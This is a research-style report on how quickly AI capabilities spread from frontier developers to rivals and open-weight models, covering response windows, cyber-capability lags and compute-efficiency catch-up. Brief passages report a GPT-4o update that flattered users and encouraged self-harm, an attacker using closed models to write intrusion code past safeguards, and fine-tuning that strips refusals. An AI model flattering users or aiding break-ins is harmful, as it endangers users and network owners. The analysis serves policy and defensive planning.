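# How much time there is to respond as AI capabilities spread across developers and countries

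## What is the time to respond, and when does it start and end?

The response window for an AI capability starts when responders can foresee or observe the capability and ends when it is available outside its first developer's control. Responders are those who could reduce harm from the capability, such as software companies that fix flaws, hospitals and power utilities that install the fixes, and governments that write rules or negotiate with one another. A capability is something an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability, such as breaking into a given kind of computer network in half of all attempts. The stated level affects when the window starts and ends, because a model that succeeds half the time can come many months before one that almost never fails.

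The frontier is the level of performance of the best model at a given date. Few companies reach it, because doing so takes a lot of money and a strong research team. Others match the result later, and eventually anyone can. Diffusion is this spread of capabilities to other developers, users and countries. The catch-up lag is the time between the first model with a capability and the first model of another kind, such as a rival company's or a downloadable one, that matches it.

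Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that capabilities spread even if the leading companies share nothing, because training a model to any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper. They call the time before many poorer groups can reproduce a capability the "critical period", and say it limits how effective protective measures can be.

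### Closed and open-weight models

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. They account for most of the differences between language models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

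The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests, while an open-weight developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Open-weight is a weaker term than open source, since most such releases leave out the training data and training code.

For the response window, the important difference between hosted and downloadable models is what the developer can do after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do when it hosts its own model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The company has none of these powers over a downloaded copy.

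*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same if testers had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A hosting site can make a model harder to find by removing it, but existing copies still work and people can keep sharing them.

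Safeguards also don't reliably stay in place once a model's weights are released. Many of the protections around a closed model are separate filters that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove the refusals, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training undoes any safeguard. Protective techniques can at most make the removal laborious.

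Developers of open models accept that a release cannot be reversed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, calls such releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework also lists benefits of openness, including independent scrutiny, use on private data, and models that defenders can adapt and run on their own machines. These benefits are real, but they do not restore the controls lost on release, so any protection after that has to come from outside the model.

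### Where the clock starts

Responders could count the time to respond from a credible forecast of a capability, from the first model that has it, or from the day the public learns of it.

Counting from a forecast gives the longest time to respond, but on the weakest evidence. The forecast can be based on a trend in test results or on a developer's own trials. In 2025 OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. By OpenAI's account, no model had reached that point, but the statement was specific enough for someone to begin work on defences. The risk in starting this early is that the forecast may be wrong, or that nobody in authority will believe it even if it is right.

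The first model with the capability usually exists inside the company that trained it for some time before release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes the date when the capability first exists from two later dates, when it enters widely used products and when society begins to change as a result. With past technologies, these stages were often far apart. The first date matters most for security, because a dangerous capability can do damage well before most people or firms have adopted it. That date can be hard to determine. Tests establish narrow skills fairly well, but the broad abilities that cause the most concern are difficult to verify in a laboratory, so a developer may have a capability without knowing it.

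Public disclosure is the easiest date to establish and the one that matters to most responders. Between the first internal model and disclosure, only the developer and anyone it chooses to tell can act. Heim and Pilz therefore want governments to set up channels through which the largest developers share information about new capabilities early. A government with such a channel has more time to respond to the same capability than a hospital without one.

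### Where the clock stops

When the time to respond ends depends on whose access matters. If the worry is a race between companies, it ends when a rival has the capability, even if no customer can use it. If the worry is misuse, it more naturally ends when the public can use the capability, because a second company that guards its model as carefully as the first changes little. The company can still watch for abuse and ban accounts while the public can reach the capability only through its service, but not once people can download the weights.

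A person with an ordinary computer may be unable to run a model even if they can download it. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among attackers with resources. If the time to respond ends when people can run a model at home, it ends later, though perhaps not much later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

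An organisation's time to respond can end before any open release, because attackers can misuse closed models or gain unauthorised access to restricted ones. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes an attacker who gave vague, unskilled instructions to two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and let Claude research targets and write the code for break-ins. The safeguards on those services did not prevent this. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners, through one of the company's vendors.

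OpenAI's o3 shows how much the answer depends on which dates are used. OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 20 December 2024 and released it to the public on 16 April 2025. Epoch AI gives it 147.3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score. Grok 4, from the rival company xAI, came out on 9 July 2025 and scored 147.4. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 27 January 2026 and scored 148.2. The months between these dates give the following windows.

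| Start | End: public can use o3 | End: a rival's model matches it (Grok 4) | End: open weights match it (Kimi K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces o3 | 3.8 months | 6.6 months | 13.2 months |
| OpenAI releases o3 | none | 2.8 months | 9.4 months |

These figures are an illustration, not a measurement of the usual lag. The score is for the version that OpenAI released in April, so the upper row assumes that the model it announced in December was about as strong. The matches are also uncertain, because Epoch's error range for each score is about ten points wide. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.8, which is close enough that it could count as the first match. Counting it would shorten both figures in the last column by six months. Since January 2026, open-weight models have lagged by an average of about four months on the same index.

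A statement that society has "six months" to respond means little unless the speaker gives the start and end dates and the standard for deciding that a capability has been matched.

### The adaptation buffer

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposed adaptation as a complement to changing the AI systems themselves. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the time available to adapt.

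In Toner's version, the buffer begins with a clear forecast that a specific capability is coming and ends when that capability is widely available. The time between is for work on defences, much of which need not involve AI. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and extending disease monitoring. She thought the Deep Research statement already counted as a clear forecast, so the buffer for that capability had begun and it was time to start this work.

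*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes the buffer as running from the first demonstration of a capability to its wide availability. This leaves out the months between forecast and demonstration, which Toner counts. The two definitions give different lengths for the same events, so anyone comparing estimates needs to know which definition each one uses.

Toner's choice follows from her interest in lengthening the buffer. Developers can delay its end by holding back open releases for some months, and forecasters and testers can make it start earlier by identifying a capability sooner. She favours both, but opposes attempts to indefinitely prevent capabilities from spreading.

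She also admits that the buffer may be too short, or the defences too hard to put in place. One of her examples is a problem for the whole scheme: someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The weights would already have been released before anyone knew what the models could do. A window that starts from the first demonstration would then have zero length, and only a forecast would have given any warning.

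Toner limits the idea to misuse, where people have long experience of adapting to tools that also help criminals. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The idea of a buffer rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whichever models are the most capable at the time. A fixed-capability target covers any model with a given level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack the American power grid.

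Training the best model in the world has become more expensive, so the number of organisations to watch stays small and their computing centres are large enough to find. Matching a fixed level of capability, however, keeps getting cheaper. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

She compares AI with nuclear weapons, where controls have worked because a bomb needs a large amount of highly enriched uranium. If the amount and level of enrichment needed kept dropping, inspectors could manage at first by watching mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough field, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year.

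Some measures therefore suit one target and not the other. Export controls on advanced chips can limit how many organisations can build the huge clusters needed for frontier training, but they cannot stop someone from running eight graphics cards in a basement. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner applied the same reasoning to safety rules. She favoured rules that track the newest and most capable models, whose risks nobody yet knows, rather than a fixed threshold of computing power.

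A lead is therefore different from a response window. In Heim and Pilz's model, by the time a smaller company reaches a dangerous capability, the largest developer has already moved on to a more dangerous one. Its lead hasn't shrunk, but the window for the original capability has closed. A defender with access to the leader's newer model may be able to use it against attackers who have the older one. Toner grants that this can work in some cases. Heim and Pilz expect it to work better in software than in biology, where attack may have a lasting advantage over defence.

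### Time to spare

A window of nine months is long for a defence that takes three and useless for one that takes two years. What matters is the difference:

time to spare = response window − (time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out)

A positive result means the defence is in place before the capability is widely available, and a negative result shows how late the defence is. The time to notice runs from the start of the window until the responsible people learn of the capability. If the window starts only when they learn of the capability, the time to notice is zero, and subtracting the delay before they learned would count that delay twice.

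In an invented example, analysts forecast a capability three months before the first model has it, and a model with open weights has it six months after that first model. The time to respond, from the forecast to the open-weights model, is nine months. The responsible agency reads the forecast on the day it appears, takes two months to decide on a defence, and needs another nine months to install it. The defence is ready after eleven months, two months after the open-weights model has the capability.

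Small changes to the assumptions can greatly affect whether the agency finishes in time. If it had ignored the forecast and begun when the first model appeared, it would have had six months to respond and finished five months late. If the developer had also said nothing about its model for two months, the agency would have finished seven months late. It would have finished just in time if the forecast had come two months earlier, the open release had come two months later, or the installation had taken two months less.

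A defence that is not fully installed in time can still be useful. If installation in the example proceeds at an even pace, seven-ninths of the systems have the defence when the open weights appear, and the rest get it over the next two months. The order of installation then matters as much as the average speed, which is why Ee and Kraprayoon want defenders to start with services such as water and electricity, and with software that many sectors depend on.

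Attackers also need time to prepare, which in principle gives defenders a few extra weeks, but Toner does not expect this to help much. In the interview, she contrasted a teenager in a basement, who can try a new model almost immediately, with the thousands of American infrastructure operators who would have to work through very old code and complicated rules about what they may update and when.

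## How many months do open-weight models trail the best closed models?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four months on average, but its method favors open-weight models. A stricter rule applied to the same scores gives six months, and open developers took more than eight months to reach GPT-5's level. Tests of hacking skill mostly put the lag between four and seven months. On tests with private questions, the lag has been as long as ten months.

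### How Epoch AI measures the lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. No single benchmark can compare models across the whole period since 2023, because nearly every recent model passes the tasks that separated the best models of that year, and almost any 2023 model would have scored near zero on today's hard tasks. The ECI addresses this with a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so Epoch can compare two AI models that have no test in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

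Epoch AI calculated the lag for 2026 by averaging the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that one. The lag for the day is the number of days since that date. Between open releases, the lag usually grows by a day every day, which a simple comparison of release dates would not capture.

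Epoch's definition of "significantly better" is generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times using a method called a bootstrap, each time drawing benchmark results at random from the original set, with some repeated and others left out. Epoch treats an open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier closed leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, even if the closed model scores higher in the other 95%.

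Under this rule, the average lag was four months. It rises to six if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months since January 2023.

The average gap was 7 points in the earlier period and 8 in the later one (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That is about twice the four-month lag, partly because of the 5% rule and partly because the lag is measured backwards from the open model.

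### The wait for a given capability

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights on 20 April 2026, and Epoch gives it 151.6 points. Counting only the standard version of each model, the first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025. GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.1 (149.7) scored slightly lower. Kimi K2.6 therefore trailed the best closed models by 153 days, or five months.

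The 5% rule can shorten the measured lag a lot. Suppose Kimi K2.6 beat OpenAI's models of December 2025 in one recalculation out of twenty, but not the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. Its lag on its release day would be 74 days.

A government that began preparing for GPT-5's capabilities on 7 August 2025 would have had 256 days, or more than eight months, before Kimi K2.6 became the first open-weight model to reach 150 points. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of that score on 7 April. If that counts as a match, the government would have had 243 days.

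The 153-day and 256-day figures are both estimates of how far Kimi K2.6 trailed the best closed models. They differ by the 103 days during which closed models did not improve on GPT-5's level. The government counted from the start of that period, which gives 256 days. Counting from the end gives 153 days, and the reason for doing so is that the best closed models were no better than Kimi K2.6 until then.

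The 256 days are the relevant figure for responding to a particular capability. A hospital or a software company prepares for something specific that a model can do, and its time to prepare runs from the first model that can do it to the first downloadable one. The 153 days measure how far behind the open developers are now, which matters more to investors and rival companies.

Even the longer figure depends on what counts as a match. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, well within the margin of error for GPT-5, and counting it as a match would cut the wait to 173 days. Any average of such waits is also biased toward shorter ones, because a wait can be measured only once it has ended, so the average leaves out capabilities that open models have not yet reached.

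### General ability since the middle of 2026

The newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open release, Raschka counted back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. This method gives a lag of 153 days for Kimi K2.6.

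Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Among older models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

When Raschka measured the lag, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. The lag is shorter when measured on the day of a strong open-weight release than a month later, even if the best models are the same.

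The choice of index matters about as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the same kind of count to another Artificial Analysis index and put GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, 3.4 months behind closed models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, ran its own tests and found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

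### Hacking skill

General indexes mix mathematics, science questions and programming, so they are an indirect guide to how soon a dangerous skill will spread. The most detailed comparison on cybersecurity alone is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI gave the models 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled software does, and allowed five attempts at each. It rated the difficulty of each task by the experience a person would need, from a technical job with little security knowledge to ten or more years in security. It also had the models carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks. The attack on one network of about 20 machines has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours.

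On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In the network attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

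The estimate applies only to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was five months behind on the separate tasks. In the network attack, however, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking skill.

AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer tests of this kind. A model can also get stuck in these tests either because it cannot do the next step or because it cannot keep a long job going. A defender might still care more about these results, since a real break-in needs the whole sequence of steps. The results don't show that a model could break into a well-run company, because the simulated networks had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms.

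The open models were also cheaper. A full run on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker who waits for the open version can afford more attempts on the same budget.

Other measurements of hacking skill are close to AISI's. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the lag about four months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts to measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Open models trailed by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Task length had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so on that trend open models could complete tasks about half as long as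 closed models could.

Epoch AI has since built a version of its index for cybersecurity alone. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model on this index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, which matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Open models may take more or less time to match the next capability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when an open model will match them. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's tests.

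### Tests that developers can train for

In a 2026 comparison, the most recent lags between closed and open-weight models were four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The comparison covers nine public and eight private benchmarks and takes most of its data from Epoch's collection. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open model passing the same score, usually at steps of five percentage points. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Because each lag is measured at a fixed level of performance, it is close to the time a defender has before open models reach that level.

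The likely reason is that a developer can train a model on a public benchmark's questions or very similar tasks, which raises the model's score by more than its general ability. Closed developers can do this too, but open developers seem to do it more. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its own four-month estimate may be too low.

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. Z.ai had placed the model's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. But CAISI found that the model performed well below the older Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language.

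| Test | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser) | public | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. Training for public tests can't fully explain the difference, because GLM-5.2 is also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public. Difficulty also matters. All three models get nearly everything right in mathematics, so that test could not reveal even a large gap, while PortBench and ExploitBench are hard enough to reveal one.

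The same caution applies to the 17 benchmarks. The private ones include all three in the reasoning category, where the lag was longest, so some of the difference may come from the kind of task. The clocks also required many judgements about whether a benchmark had tested the right models, and an AI model made most of them under human direction. Two of the private sources probably favour closed models. OpenAI had access to part of the FrontierMath mathematics test, and the companies behind closed models could see ARC-AGI puzzle questions when testers ran them through those companies' services. If this access raised the closed models' scores, the lag measured on private benchmarks is somewhat too long.

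Still, the lag also exceeded six months on an unusual task that few developers are likely to have trained for. In a September 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months in answering questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### Models nobody outside has seen, and models nobody has pushed

All these lags start when a closed model reaches the public or outside testers, but its developer has had it for longer. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it took 114 days to release Claude Fable 5, the first version for the general public.

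Open-weight models' lag behind GPT-4 would be seven months longer if it were counted from the end of GPT-4's training instead of its release. Only OpenAI and anyone it told about the model could have used those months to prepare.

Too little elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model, has the opposite effect and can make open models look weaker than they are. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese open models through other companies' servers, where faults in the setup can lower the scores without anyone noticing.

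The amount of computing a tester allows can matter more than any of this. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could handle security tasks of 3.1 hours when allowed to produce and read two million tokens (pieces of text), and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million. A fair comparison would give each model as much computing as an attacker would, and attackers can afford more with a cheap model.

Training models to do well on public tests makes the published lags too short, as does leaving out unreleased models. Failing to draw out the full abilities of open models makes the lags too long. The first two effects look larger, because lags on public and private tests differ by about four months and the delay before a release can be as long, while AISI says it underestimates open models only slightly. For broad abilities, the six months from Epoch's strict rule is therefore a better starting point than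 the four months from its lenient rule. For hacking, there is less reason to lengthen the estimate of four to seven months, because it already rests on tests that governments and independent researchers ran.

### Running a model at home

In August 2025, Epoch estimated that models that run on a gaming graphics card can match the frontier within 6 to 12 months. Epoch's list of work on open-weight models had no newer estimate at the end of October 2026, so it isn't known whether the lag for home computers has changed.

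The open-weight models that set the records in this section are too large for a gaming card. Kimi K2, the first of Moonshot's series, has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 500 gigabytes of memory, and the largest gaming cards have about 32. Home users have to wait for a much smaller model to become equally good. When Epoch made its estimate, open models of any size lagged by three months on average, so home users waited roughly three to nine months longer.

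For most kinds of misuse, the earlier date is probably the one to plan for. Anyone can rent suitable computers by the hour, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2. A full attack on AISI's simulated network costs $46, which would stop very few criminals. The home computer matters more for people who have almost no money or who don't want a cloud company to have a record of what they ran.

### Whether the lag is changing

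The measurements disagree even on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, while Epoch's estimate of the overall lag rose from three months to four. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has since grown on both public and private tests.

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into periods, each beginning when a closed developer finds a new way to make models more useful, and measure the lag in each period with benchmarks from that time. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the period of reasoning models. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the period of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software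 tools. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag halves with every period.

The apparent fall in the lag rests on only three periods and depends on which models mark the start and end of each. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable to work with, although GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of it and did better on their own tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, down less than a third from 8.5 months for reasoning models. The reasoning figure is also open to question. In Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 reached the level of o1-preview after 130 days (4.3 months), about half the time Cloutier and colleagues give. If the lag was 4.3 months for reasoning models and 4.8 to 6 for agents, it would not have fallen.

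Their division into periods is still useful because it explains why the lag rises and falls. The lag is long just after a closed developer finds something new, and it shrinks as others work out how to copy it. A trend line that starts near a peak and ends near a low point will make open-weight models look as if they are steadily catching up.

Extrapolating the lag can go badly wrong. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index and projected that they would reach zero on 3 December. Doubleword, which sells software for running AI models, offered the date partly as a joke and warned that one index doesn't give the whole picture. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

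Some people now expect the lag to grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open models were three to six months behind in September 2026, and suggests the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models. Nobody has measured a nine-month lag on a general index yet. But a new closed model can open a wide gap in scores before the lag in months can be measured. Late in 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's main index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, and nobody will know how long open developers need to close that gap until they have closed it.

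## Why does a capability become cheaper to reproduce?

Training a model to a fixed level gets cheaper because each dollar buys more computing and because developers learn to get more out of each computing operation. At the rates researchers have estimated, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget could match the leader's model 7 to 25 months later. Some recent open-weight models seem to have caught up sooner with less than a tenth of the leader's computing. Falling costs therefore probably explain only part of how quickly they caught up, although estimates of the computing used are poor.

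### From spending to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the fall in cost with a simple model. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Money buys compute, and compute produces performance:

compute = f_h(spending)

performance = f_a(compute)

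The hardware function, f_h, gives the compute that a sum of money buys. The algorithm function, f_a, gives the performance, such as accuracy on a test, that a developer can get from that compute with enough training data. Combining them gives performance as a function of spending, f_a(f_h(spending)), which Pilz and colleagues call compute efficiency.

A capability becomes cheaper to reproduce because both hardware and algorithms improve. The amount of compute a dollar buys on the graphics processors used for AI has roughly doubled every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would make a fixed result about 160 times cheaper in four years. The actual fall was similar. Training a program to correctly label 93% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than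 $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Better compute efficiency makes a given level of performance cost less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also lets every developer, including the richest, get a better model for the same budget (the performance effect).

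### Why the biggest spenders stay ahead

Suppose a capability would cost $1 billion to train today and the cost falls tenfold each year. A leading company spends $100 million on a training run, a smaller company $10 million and a university group $1 million. The leader reaches the capability after one year, the smaller company after two and the university group after three. By then, the leader's $100 million buys 100 times as much training as the capability needs, so the leader has probably found newer capabilities that the other two can't yet afford.

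The figures are invented, but the order of events is the one Pilz and colleagues describe. They also note that performance usually rises smoothly, while a particular skill, such as adding three-digit numbers, can appear suddenly. The leading developer may then be the only one with that skill until the next developer crosses the same threshold.

This basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer benefits equally from new techniques, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions don't hold in practice, which favours leading developers. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, more than 20 times the cost of GPT-3. It published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these details for GPT-4. Google and Amazon also design their own chips and probably pay less to use them than their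 customers do.

Leading developers may also be better placed to find new techniques. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reviewed past advances and concluded that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A small company could not have found them through experiments that used little compute, but it could use them once someone else had published the method.

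The third assumption is wrong in a way that helps followers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, others get the capability without paying for the training.

Large training runs are also becoming common. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If current trends continue, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts understate the spread of capabilities, because 10^26 FLOP will train a better model in 2030 than it did in 2025.

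### Ceilings and small models

A leader cannot stay ahead on a task once improving its model no longer makes the model more useful for that task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve them. The limit can also come from how a model is used. An app that responds to a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from recognising rare words. In both cases, the performance effect shrinks for the leader while the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up.

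A ceiling does not change when a follower reaches the capability. It matters because defenders may be counting on a stronger model than the attackers have, and near a ceiling none exists. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a large company could still run more copies of its model, or run them faster. Without that advantage, the outcome depends on whether the capability is more useful for attack or for defence.

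Some dangerous capabilities may never have needed a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used. The cost of compute would do little to delay other developers from reproducing a specialised biological model of that size.

### How long a follower has to wait

The model implies a simple formula for the catch-up lag. Suppose the leader reaches a capability by spending B dollars, and compute efficiency multiplies by g each year. After t years, the same capability costs B/g^t. A follower that spends B/k can afford it when g^t equals k, so:

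lag in years = ln k / ln g

The table gives the lag in months for several values of k and g.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Follower spends 1/2 | Follower spends 1/10 | Follower spends 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 8 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 times | 5 | 15 | 31 |
| 16 times | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 times | 2 | 7 | 13 |

A follower's wait grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's budget and its own, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. If efficiency grows quickly, it is therefore difficult to keep a capability from poorly funded groups for long.

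In the formula, the lag does not depend on what the leader spends after it reaches the capability. A leader that triples its budget will find new capabilities sooner, but its rivals will reach the old one at the same time as before. A follower can shorten the lag by increasing its own spending. Doubling its budget every year has the same effect as doubling g, so at g = 3 a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget waits 15 months instead of 25.

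When k compares budgets, g has to include cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. Most published estimates cover only algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold each year and compute per dollar doubles every two years, g is 4.2, and a follower with a tenth of the budget waits 19 months. When k compares compute, the estimate for algorithms can be used as g.

Real progress is also less regular than a constant g implies. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues note that algorithms usually improve through separate inventions. A follower's wait for a particular capability can therefore be much shorter or longer than the formula gives, depending on when the next invention arrives.

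### How fast algorithms are improving

The lowest rate in the table comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of about three each year. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

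Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the statistical method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their estimates were higher than those in earlier work, though they considered the two broadly consistent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain at severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, which is why the table includes a rate of six. It also warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift the estimates almost tenfold.

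*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports the highest rates. The paper, from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. The slope implies that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

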